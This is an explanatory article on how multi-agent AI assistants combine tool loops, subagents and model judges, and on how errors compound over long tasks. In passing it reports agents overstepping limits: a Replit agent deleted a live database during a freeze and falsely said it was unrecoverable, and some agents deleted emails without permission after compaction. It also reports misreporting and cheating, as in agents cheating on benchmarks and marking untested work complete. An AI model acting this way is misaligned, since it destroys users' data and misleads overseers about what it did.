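# How deployed AI assistants combine agents, tool loops and model judges, and where the combinations fail

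## The parts of these systems and the ways their outputs are combined

Many AI assistants sold in 2026 combine several requests to a language model, a program that reads text (and often images) and writes text in reply. A user who asks for a market comparison or a bug fix gets one answer, but to produce it, one model may have divided the job, others may have searched the web or edited files, and another may have graded the result. Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and xAI (Grok) all sell assistants of this kind.

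The companies build from the same few parts but name them differently. Anthropic calls the agent in charge a "lead agent", OpenAI calls it a "root agent" and xAI calls it a "leader agent". The model that evaluates the work is a "grader" in Anthropic's manuals and usually a "judge" in research papers.

### From a model call to an agent

The smallest unit is the **model call**, which consists of one request to a language model and the text it returns. A program that sends a customer's email to a model and gets back a one-line summary has made one model call. The model retains nothing between calls, so each request has to contain everything the model should use, including any earlier messages. A model's **context window** is the limit on how much text it can take into account at once.

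An **agent** is a large language model (LLM) that works towards a goal by using tools repeatedly. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is anything that software can run at the model's request, such as a web search or a file edit. A coding agent trying to repair a failing test might read a file, change a line, run the test, read the error and change another line.

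The cycle behind this is the **tool loop**. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes it for a **computer-use agent**, which operates a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard, or through a browser. The developer's application sends Claude a task, such as saving a picture of a cat to the desktop, and a list of permitted tools. Claude replies with one or more actions in a fixed format, such as clicking at given coordinates and then taking a screenshot. The application performs them in order on a virtual machine and returns "OK" for the click and an image for the screenshot. Claude then chooses its next actions. The loop ends when it replies with only text. Google's *Computer use* describes the same cycle, in which the model receives a goal and a screenshot and returns a suggested interface action.

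Two features of the loop affect its reliability. The "OK" means only that the click took place, so the agent needs a fresh screenshot to find out what the click did. The loop also normally stops when the model treats the task as complete, whether or not it is.

The **harness** is the ordinary software around the models that runs the tools, stores the state of the work and passes messages. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, is an example. It checks each command the model requests against the user's permission rules before running it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that testing "an agent" means testing the harness and the model together. An agent's score therefore never measures the model alone. The harness can also keep a **trace**, a record of every message, tool call and result in a run. Without one, it is hard to work out where a run went wrong.

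### Lead agents, subagents and judges

A **lead agent**, or orchestrator, divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents, called **subagents**, and merges the results. Each subagent usually does its part without seeing the others. In an example from OpenAI, a lead agent reviews a proposed change to a program by having one subagent look for errors, another for security holes and a third for missing tests, then reconciles their findings into one ranked list.

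Subagents exist largely because context windows are limited. According to Anthropic, each subagent in Claude Code works in its own context window and returns only a summary, so that search results and log files don't flood the main conversation. The drawback is that the lead agent bases its decisions on summaries. Claude Code also doesn't give subagents the tool for asking the user questions, so a subagent with an ambiguous assignment has to choose an interpretation or hand the problem back.

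OpenAI's lead agent can start, message, wait for and interrupt subagents, which can start subagents of their own, with no fixed limit on depth. By default, at most three subagents are active at once. Subagents are on by default in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*.

A program can do much of the lead agent's work. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes a mode of Claude Code in which Claude first writes a short script for the task. The script starts the subagents, handles the loops and branches, and stores the intermediate results, so only the final answer reaches Claude's context window. Such runs use dozens to hundreds of agents. The design is partly meant to keep Claude from stopping early, since a loop in code goes through every item. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) reports that when Claude works through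 a big job in one context window, it sometimes declares the job done too soon, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review.

A **judge** is a model asked to grade or compare models' work. Given a spreadsheet and a list of criteria, for example, it returns the criteria that the spreadsheet fails to meet. An **exact check** is a test run by ordinary software, such as a test suite that a repaired program must pass. Exact checks are quick and give the same answer every time, but they can reject good work that takes an unexpected form. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed one test because it found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. Judges are better suited to open-ended work such as written reports, but their verdicts vary from run to run, and developers have to calibrate them against human graders.

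Anthropic distinguishes an agent's trace from the "outcome", the final state of the environment, and this distinction matters for any kind of check. If an agent ends its run by saying it has booked a flight, a judge that reads only the trace can pass the run even when the airline's database contains no booking.

### Five ways of combining outputs

An **aggregation rule** is a procedure that turns several outputs into one. Five such rules cover nearly all the products now on sale, and most products use more than one.

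| Way of combining | What goes in | What comes out |
| :- | :- | :- |
| One after another | The output of the previous step | The output of the last step |
| Merging by a lead agent | Reports on different parts of a task | One report |
| Voting | Several answers to the same question | The answer with the most votes |
| Discussion | Each agent's answer, plus messages from the others | Revised answers, which a leader then usually sums up |
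| A judge's verdict | One piece of work and a standard, or several attempts at one task | A pass or fail with reasons, or the preferred attempt |

Every tool loop combines work in sequence, since each action starts from the state the previous one left. Whole agents can also run in sequence. With the Claude Code setting called ultracode, a single request may start three workflows in turn, which study the code, change it and verify the change. Claude Research, Anthropic's research assistant, ends with a separate agent that adds the citations. OpenAI advises developers to prefer a single agent when each step depends directly on the one before, since splitting such a task saves no time.

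Research assistants and coding assistants with subagents usually combine outputs by merging them. One of Anthropic's sample requests for Claude Code asks for a study of how three competitors limit traffic to their services. Agents read the companies' public documents in parallel, and the assistant then compares the approaches. The merging step waits for all the agents, but it may not receive a result from each one. In Anthropic's sample script for auditing a set of files, an agent that hits an unrecoverable error leaves an empty entry in the list of results, and the script's last line removes the empty entries. A person reading the audit would not see that a file was missing.

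Voting needs several answers to the same question, in a form that software can count, so it divides the work differently from merging. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, illustrates the difference with two products of that year. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy gave every agent the same task, while Claude Research gave each a different one. Current products often use voting to decide on small parts of an answer. Claude Code's built-in research command searches the web from several angles, has agents cross-check the sources, takes a vote on each claim and omits the claims that fail from its report. If the agents cannot check a claim, for example because of a rate limit, the report lists it as unverified and does not count the missing votes against it.

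In a discussion, agents read one another's messages before they settle on an answer. Claude Code's agent teams work this way. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* still labels them experimental, and they are off by default. Each teammate has its own context window and mailbox. Teammates claim jobs from a shared task list, message each other directly and can challenge each other's findings, and the team lead writes up the result. xAI's *Multi Agent* describes a similar system, in which a request to the Grok 4.20 multi-agent model launches 4 or 16 agents that discuss the question before a leader agent writes the answer. The user receives the leader's answer and tool calls, but the other agents' reasoning and outputs are encrypted, so the user can't tell whether the agents agreed unless the leader says so.

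A product can use a judge to send an agent's work back for revision, as in the feature that Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes for developers who build their own agents. The developer writes a rubric, a list of criteria for the finished work. When the agent finishes, a judge marks the work against the rubric and returns either "satisfied" or "needs revision" with an explanation. The judge has a separate context window so that the agent's choices do not influence it. If the work needs revision, the agent tries again, for up to three rounds by default and twenty at most. If the rounds run out before the work passes, no further evaluation follows, and the developer is left with work that has never passed.

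The other job is choosing among attempts. An **attempt** is one complete run of an agent at a task. In what Anthropic calls a tournament, several agents each make an attempt at the same task using different approaches, and a judge compares the attempts two at a time until one is left.

Companies also use model judges to evaluate their products. To test its research assistant, Anthropic had a model score each report from 0 to 1 against a rubric that included factual accuracy and source quality. These scores go into a statistic and don't change the reports, so the judge's errors mislead the developer instead of reaching the user, as they would inside a product.

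An outside observer cannot always tell whether a system includes a judge. A member of a Claude Code agent team, for example, may have to send the team lead a plan for approval before it edits anything. Claude Code approves the request as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. The user's permission rules still apply to the edits that follow.

### Ordering a laptop

Suppose a user asks an assistant to compare three suppliers and order the cheapest laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. The lead agent starts three subagents, one for each supplier, and each searches its supplier's website and reports a laptop model, a price and a delivery date. The lead agent merges the reports into a recommendation. A computer-use agent then opens the chosen supplier's website and fills in the order form. A judge checks the form, and if it passes, the computer-use agent submits the order.

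This system uses three of the five rules. The lead agent merges the reports; the recommendation, form and check follow one after another; and the form goes out only if the judge approves it. Voting would not help with the three reports, because they answer different questions. It would help if three agents all looked up the price at the same supplier and one misread it. The subagents could also discuss which offer is best, but each would need to see what the others had found.

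All of this is close to what the makers document. OpenAI lists filling out forms first among the uses of its computer-use tools, and its examples include checks. In one, the model makes a visitor's badge for Mira, and a script confirms that the page reads "Badge ready: Mira" before it reports success. Software could check the quantity and delivery address in the laptop order just as exactly, but it could not so easily check whether the lead agent had picked the right laptop. The laptop order uses a judge where OpenAI and Anthropic would have a person. OpenAI's booking demonstration asks for approval before it submits anything, and Anthropic advises developers to have a person confirm financial transactions.

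Now suppose that one supplier's website shows prices without sales tax and the other two include it. Each subagent copies its price correctly. The lead agent compares the three figures correctly and recommends the supplier whose price leaves out the tax. The computer-use agent enters the recommended laptop in the order form. The judge checks the form against the recommendation, finds that they match, and approves the order. The user pays more than either of the other suppliers would have charged.

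The fault in the laptop order lay in the information passed between the parts of the system. Nobody had asked the subagents whether their prices included tax, and the judge never saw the websites. This differs from the more familiar kind of failure, in which an agent's mistakes can, as Anthropic warns, "propagate and compound" as it keeps working. The laptop order had hardly any mistakes to propagate, and a developer who tested the subagents, the lead agent, the computer-use agent and the judge separately, each on its own job, would have found nothing wrong with any of them. The reliability of the whole system therefore depends on how the parts' outputs are combined, as well as on how reliable each part is.

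## The tool loop: how errors add up over many steps

The laptop order went wrong even though the computer-use agent filled in the form perfectly, and real agents also make mistakes. Ordering one laptop can take dozens of clicks and keystrokes, so a seemingly negligible error rate per action can add up to a serious one for the whole order. How serious depends on how many errors the agent catches and whether it can still undo them.

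### One cycle and its errors

Suppose the agent has reached the supplier's product page and has to select 32 gigabytes of memory. The harness first sends the model a screenshot, a text list of the page's buttons, fields and labels, or both. The model can misread either one. In the screenshot, only a thin border may mark the selected memory option, and the text list may lack a price that the website displays as an image.

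The model then chooses an action, such as a click at a given point. The typical error is a wrong target, such as when the click lands on the 16-gigabyte option next to the intended one, or when the agent picks the right option for the wrong laptop.

Next the harness carries out the click. If the page is still loading, a late banner can push the buttons down, so a well-aimed click lands on something else. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), which studies agents on desktop computers, lists slow rendering, keyboard focus, leftover selections and unrelated dialog boxes among the factors that change the effect of the same intended action.

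The agent should end the cycle by taking a new screenshot. Some agents skip this step, or take the screenshot too early, and continue as if the memory option were selected. This last error makes the other three worse, because a new screenshot would often have revealed them while one more click could still fix them.

### Multiplying the steps

In the simplest model of a run, every step succeeds with the same probability p, no step affects any other, and one failed step ruins the task. Two steps then both succeed with probability p × p, and a run of n steps succeeds with probability

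success = p^n

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will get all 100 steps of a task right only 37% of the time. To succeed on 90% of 100-step tasks, it needs a per-step success rate of about 99.9% (the hundredth root of 0.9).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the same equation for task length in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. An agent with per-step accuracy p has an even chance of completing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. The more accurate agent would lead by only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps, but it could complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

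The number of steps depends on the agent as well as the task. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests computer-use agents on individual interface components, successful runs took about 1.3 to 3 times as many actions as the median human, depending on the model and on how it operated the page. If each action succeeds 99% of the time, an agent that needs 90 actions completes the task 40% of the time, compared with 74% if it needed only the 30 actions a person takes.

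The harshest assumption in p^n is that the agent never repairs anything. Let e be the error rate per step, so that e = 1 − p, and let r be the share of errors that the agent notices and repairs. The rate of errors that do lasting damage is then e(1 − r), and

success = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps (e) and repairs 80% of those errors (r), the lasting error rate is 0.2% per step, and the chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 82%. An agent that averages one error in 100 steps can therefore be fairly dependable if it checks its work. Reaching 90% success would require repairing about nine errors in ten. The formula slightly overestimates success because it ignores the steps that repairs add and the chance that a repair itself goes wrong.

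### From steps to hours

Counting steps is a poor way to compare tasks, because one agent may click through twenty menus where another types a single command. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, instead measures a task by how long a human expert needs to do it. An agent's **50% time horizon** is the length of task, in human time, at which it should succeed half the time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the time horizon doesn't measure how long the agent itself works.

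Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work. Success then decays like a radioactive element:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% horizon. The formula is p^n with minutes in place of steps. A system that succeeds half the time on 8-hour tasks has a failure rate of about 0.14% per minute. Its success rate is 90% on tasks of about 1.2 hours, 99% on tasks of about 7 minutes, and 25% on 16-hour tasks. Under this model, an agent that can do a day's work cannot simply do two days' work in a row, because it has to succeed on both days.

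The half-life model fitted the early data reasonably well. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, that gives 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15. Across models, though, METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. Newer data also depart from the model.

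Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution from survival analysis, which can be written as S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ), where κ (kappa) sets the curve's shape. At κ = 1 it is the half-life model. Below 1, the failure rate per minute falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. At κ = 0.6, the system with the 8-hour horizon reaches 90% success only on tasks of about 21 minutes.

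Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that reproduces METR's figures, allows a comparison for models released in 2026. The last two columns show the results of applying the two formulas to each model's 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon under the half-life model | 80% horizon if κ = 0.6 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 0.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 0.9 hours |
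| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.1 hours | 1.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 1.2 hours | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 hours | 2.6 hours |

The half-life model is too optimistic in every row, but I would not rely on the exact numbers. METR estimates both horizons from one fitted curve, and the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5 to 61 hours. Very high reliability is even harder to estimate. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's own curve, and the data do not show which curve is right.

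Performance on long tasks is also hard to measure, because only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or more, and some models cheat. METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could handle tasks that take a person about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, but considered neither figure robust.

### Are the steps independent?

The curves compare short tasks with other, longer tasks and do not follow any run from start to finish, so a falling failure rate cannot show that agents become safer as they work through a task. The rate could fall only because the longer tasks differ from the short ones.

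If half the tasks in a pool have an error rate of 0.1% per step and the other half 1%, an agent completes 90% of the first half and 37% of the second at 100 steps, or 64% overall. Extending that average with p^n predicts 1% success at 1,000 steps, but the true figure is 18%, nearly all of it from the easier tasks. The failure rate therefore seems to fall as runs get longer, although it is constant within every run. More generally, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no curve of METR's or Hamilton's form, however precisely measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises within a task.

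Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. A GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes always succeeded on around a third of METR's tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examine how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for an AI, and the relation is uneven. By their count, as Zhao reports it, all runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that would be expected under independence. Much of what looks like bad luck in a single run is therefore a lasting mismatch between the agent and the task, which a second try will not fix.

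Zhao used these repeated runs to separate differences between tasks from changes within a task, and found no clear evidence that any model's failure rate fell during a task. For five leading models in METR's older data, including o3 and GPT-5, the evidence suggested that it rose. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and it disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. Even the rise in the older data could mean either that errors accumulate during a run or that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs to do it.

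Sinha and colleagues tested the first possibility with a task so simple that only its length could make it hard. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, the largest Qwen3 model in the test, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

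To find out why, they replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, scoring only whether the model correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Larger models coped better with long histories but were no better at coping with errors in them. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, both with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect after 100 correct turns but less accurate when the history contained errors. This may be because language models learn to continue text the way it began, so a history full of mistakes leads them to make more.

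If an agent behaves this way, its error rate e rises after the first unrepaired error, so p^n overstates its chance of completing a long task. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. That is encouraging for newer assistants built on reasoning models, though adding numbers is very different from operating a website. Sinha and colleagues also read a published collection of failed agent runs and judged that something similar had happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of research questions, and 33% on WebShop, a simulated shop. They based these rough estimates on written descriptions of the failures.

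Of the remedies they tried, asking models to recheck the total at each turn gave mixed results. The checks used up the context window and introduced arithmetic mistakes of their own. Showing the model only the most recent turns worked better. This was possible because the latest total contained everything the model needed, but in most real tasks the early part of the run still matters. Compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary, can also hide old errors from the model if the summary does not repeat them.

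### Computer-use agents in late 2026

OSWorld, the standard test of computer-use agents, consists of tasks in ordinary desktop software and uses scripts to check the results. On the verified version, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in August 2026 with at most 100 steps per task, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The best entry, a system called Intelligence-Indeed Agent, scored 90.2%. If a typical task took 30 steps, a score of 86% would imply that the agent makes an error it never fixes on about 0.5% of steps.

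OSWorld 2.0 leaves more room for errors to accumulate. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 72.6% for runs of up to 500 steps. OpenAI reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per task. The two scores are not strictly comparable because OpenAI used only the tasks that run offline, according to Steel.dev, which keeps its own leaderboard.

Both scores give partial credit, so an agent that finds the right file and edits it correctly but saves it in the wrong folder still earns some marks. A score that requires every part of a task to be right is more useful to someone who wants to hand over a whole job. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 41.7% on that measure, according to AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)* (2026).

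An average score also doesn't show how much the outcome changes from one run to the next. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% all ten times (a measure called pass^10). In a set of three runs per task, its average success rate was 58%. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved 19% of them all three times, but it solved 45%. As in METR's data, the agent consistently solved or consistently failed many tasks, and its results on the rest varied between runs.

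*GUI-HARVEST* reports a similar spread. Over three runs, 12% to 20% of tasks, depending on the model, scored zero at least once and above zero at least once. The narrower tasks of *ComponentBench* gave steadier results when agents could use browser tools as well as the screen, and 91% to 97.5% of tasks had the same result in both of two runs.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the randomness from how three smaller language models choose their words. Two became more consistent and one became less so, but all three still failed on tasks that they had solved before. Even cosmetic changes to the desktop reduced the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved three times out of three, from 61% to 56%.

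Unclear instructions mattered more. OSWorld's scripts often require something more specific than the task description states, so an agent can choose a sensible interpretation in one run and the required one in the next. The team rewrote the descriptions to state the criteria. In other tests, it kept the original descriptions and allowed up to five retries after a failure, either with no explanation or with feedback from a simulated user. The table gives the share of tasks solved in all three runs.

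| Model | Original task | Clearer instructions | Retries without explanation | Retries with feedback |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 58% | 56% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 67% | 67% | 71% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36% | 38% | 50% | 63% |

For GPT-5 and Claude, one run with clear instructions did as well as up to five blind retries. The gains are probably larger than a user would see, because both the rewritten instructions and the feedback drew on the benchmark's grading. The retries also relied on the benchmark to report each failure, whereas in real use somebody has to notice it, and trying again has to be harmless.

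### Actions that cannot be undone

Suppose the agent is ordering a laptop. It clicks "Place order", and the connection drops before the confirmation page loads. The screen looks the same whether or not the order went through. A harness that retries failed actions without checking whether they went through will click again, and the user may receive two laptops.

Irreversible actions limit the recovery share r. If a fifth of an agent's errors cannot be undone, r cannot exceed 80%. An agent that made an error in 1% of steps would then complete 100 steps only 82% of the time, even if it repaired every reversible error.

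Programmers avoid double orders by making actions **repeat-safe** (idempotent), meaning that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Setting a quantity to 1 is repeat-safe, but pressing the plus button is not. A program that orders through a supplier's software interface can attach a unique number to the request. If the same number arrives again, the supplier's server returns the first confirmation instead of creating another order. A computer-use agent on an ordinary web page can seldom do this, so it should check the order history before trying again and, if the history leaves any doubt, ask the user.

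Anthropic built its research assistant to resume from where an error occurred, because restarting is expensive and frustrates users. The harness combines automatic retries with regular **checkpoints**, which are saved states from which a run can continue. Anthropic also found that telling the agent when a tool is failing and letting it adapt worked surprisingly well.

Frequent checkpoints can make a long run much more likely to succeed. For example, a run of 100 steps, each 99% reliable, can be divided into ten blocks of ten. After each block, an exact check looks for errors, and if it finds one, the harness restores the last checkpoint and repeats the block once. A block succeeds 90% of the time on the first try and 99% of the time within two tries, so the whole run succeeds 91% of the time. Repeating the entire run once would raise success only from 37% to 60%, and would take more steps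 on average. Both calculations assume that the check catches every error and that a second try has the same chance of success as the first. Retries don't help on tasks that an agent always fails.

Restoring a checkpoint also doesn't undo what the agent has already done in the outside world. If the harness saved the state just before the agent placed the order, the resumed agent has no record of ordering anything. A well-designed harness therefore logs that the agent is about to place an order, then logs the result afterwards. If it restarts and finds only the first entry, it has to check whether the order was placed before doing anything else.

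Whether an agent's action can be undone can depend on preparations made outside the agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, publicly described how a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database during a freeze, despite instructions to change nothing. The agent told him the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. Software separation holds even when the model ignores its instructions, which were all that had enforced the freeze.

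When an action can't be undone, such as a payment, the remaining safeguard is to ask the user first, and the question has to include the facts the user needs to decide. Asking "Order the recommended laptop?" would not have helped the buyer whose supplier left out the sales tax, but showing the total from the supplier's checkout page next to the other two prices might have.

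## Keeping track of a long task: summaries, notes and handovers

An agent can follow a user's instruction to ask before paying only if the instruction is still in its context. On a short task it is, because the harness sends the user's original message with every model call. On a long task, the harness may have replaced that message hours earlier with a summary that omits the instruction.

The tool loop makes this hard to avoid, because every cycle adds an action and its result to the history that the harness has to send with the next call. Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window holds 400,000 tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex and a million in Claude Opus 4.6. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a run on ProgramBench, a test in which agents rebuild an existing program from scratch,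 produces several hundred thousand tokens on average. Models also use distant information less well as the history grows, so many systems shorten the history well before the window is full (*Slipstream*, 2026).

### What each remedy keeps and loses

| Remedy | How it works | What it keeps | What it loses |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Truncation | The harness deletes the oldest messages or tool results | Recent steps, word for word | Anything in the deleted part, often including the user's first instructions |
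| Compaction | A model summarises the history, and the agent continues from the summary | The gist of the whole run | Whatever the summary leaves out |
| Notes in files | The agent writes down findings as it works | Anything in the file, however long the run | Whatever the agent didn't write down or doesn't reread |
| Stored plan | The agent or harness keeps a list of the job's parts and their status | What is done and what comes next | The reasons for earlier decisions |
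| Handover to a fresh agent | The harness ends the session and gives a new agent a note | The state described in the note, in an otherwise empty context window | Everything outside the note and the files |

Truncation does least harm when it removes only old tool results, such as web pages the agent has already used. Anthropic reported in 2025 that this alone improved search agents' performance on an internal test by 29%. Lindenbauer and colleagues, in a 2025 experiment cited by Salle and colleagues, found that a coding agent that hid old results solved as many problems as one that summarised them, at lower cost. Both versions kept the original task description in context.

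Claude Code and Codex rely on compaction (summarizing the agent's history), according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026). If the summary condenses the latest steps as much as the rest, the agent has to rediscover what it had just learned. The training method in *CompactionRL* (2026) avoids this by keeping a little recent history word for word after the summary.

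A summary can also add information that wasn't in the original history. In an example from *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), a user asks an agent to send a friend the movie titles the friend requested. The model writing the summary records sending the movie list as the next step, and the agent then sends every title it has found, including ones the friend never asked for. After compaction, the agent cannot distinguish a plan the summarising model made up from a fact the agent had established earlier. The paper also surveys 29 compaction prompts, most of which ask for decisions and next steps, which makes this kind of error more likely.

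### A rule that has to survive every summary

Say the laptop buyer's first message includes the rule "Show me the total before you pay", and each compaction keeps that rule with probability 95%. Once a summary omits it, the model writes the next summary from a text that no longer contains it, so the rule is gone for good unless the user repeats it. The chance that the rule survives k compactions is therefore

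survival = 0.95^k

which is 60% after ten compactions and 36% after twenty. Such numbers are realistic. When Salle and colleagues had the harness compact at 160,000 tokens, the GPT models went through 15 to 28 compactions per run on average.

The harness could instead store the rule in a separate list and put the list back into the context after every compaction. The rule is then at risk only once, when the harness first records it. If recording succeeds 95% of the time, the rule has a 95% chance of still being in the context after ten compactions or a hundred.

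Salle and colleagues measured the real losses on ProgramBench, whose instructions contain three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet and must write its own implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, even though the compaction prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Nearly a third of the rules were lost at the first compaction, so the losses were not steady, although the 36% left after ten compactions is about what would remain if each one kept 90%. Losses also varied widely by model. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

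### Lost rules and finished tasks

The agents that cheated on ProgramBench had started cheating before their first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they began. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence of harm. It starts from a reported incident in which Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, told the assistant OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her emails.

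In one test, an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was asked to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction, the step that replaces earlier conversation with a summary. Afterwards the harness sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the rule. When the first message after compaction repeated the rule, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so having a rule in its context does not guarantee that an agent will follow it. One summary had described the whole task as deleting promotional and spam emails.

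In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different rules into long histories of chats, tool use and web research. The summaries kept 17% of the rules on average. Most of the summarising models were small or open, and the same models kept far more when the history was short, around 90% at 10,000 tokens in the tool-use histories. Keeping the rules in a separate list worked much better. A small model read each user message and copied any rule into the list, which the harness attached to the summary. The list held 90% to 95% of the rules, and accuracy on two-option questions about what to do next rose from about 54% to 93–96%.

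Summaries lose less in real sessions with stronger models, but they omit instructions on how to work and what to leave alone more often than requirements for what to build. Salle and colleagues examined 44 Claude Code sessions and found 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction. The next summary omitted 19% of them, or 24.5% according to a second judge. It omitted 6% of the requirements for what to build, 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone.

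This is probably because an agent can recover a forgotten feature from the code on disk, whereas an instruction like "don't touch the payment module" may exist only in the conversation. That would also explain why compaction hardly affected benchmark scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Only GPT-5.3-Codex did clearly worse with early compaction, scoring 0.38 instead of about 0.60 on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers. With two runs per task, the comparison could have missed smaller effects.

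Compaction can therefore do well on a benchmark even when it loses users' rules. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), for example, compacts successful runs partway through and tests whether the agent can still finish the task. This tests progress well, but it detects a lost rule only if breaking the rule makes the task fail.

Saving the full history to disk doesn't solve the problem either, since an agent that has forgotten a rule has no reason to look for it. When the harness wrote the history to a file and told the agent where to find it, no model did measurably better than with an ordinary summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on PaperBench.

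Summarising doesn't work for some tasks. Salle and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which an agent based on GPT-5 and using compaction scored 70.5 on a web research test, but only 0.1 on a test whose answers depended on almost every line of the input.

### Handing over to a fresh agent

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a long project to one staffed by engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. According to ZenML's summary of Anthropic's design, the first session has special instructions to prepare for later ones. It writes a script that starts the application, creates a log of completed work and saves a first version of the code.

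Notes on Anthropic's post *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* list several handover failures. Some agents tried to do everything at once, ran out of context halfway and left broken code without an explanation. Later agents saw the partial progress and declared the whole project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them end to end, and a wrong entry misleads every session that reads it.

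Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it neared its context limit, a habit Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction did not fix this, because the same agent continued with a shortened history, so Anthropic had the harness clear the context and start a new agent from a structured note. Anthropic's later *Scaling Managed Agents* recommends continuing to question such additions, because they can become outdated as models improve. It gives the example of these resets, which Anthropic reconsidered after running the harness with Claude Opus 4.5.

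A project can last many times longer than any one session if agents have something reliable to hand over. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions. The agents shared one codebase, so an agent starting a new session could run the code to find out what worked.

### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

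In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The agents had to rewrite Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They also had to prove the many results it relies on that nobody had yet put into Lean.

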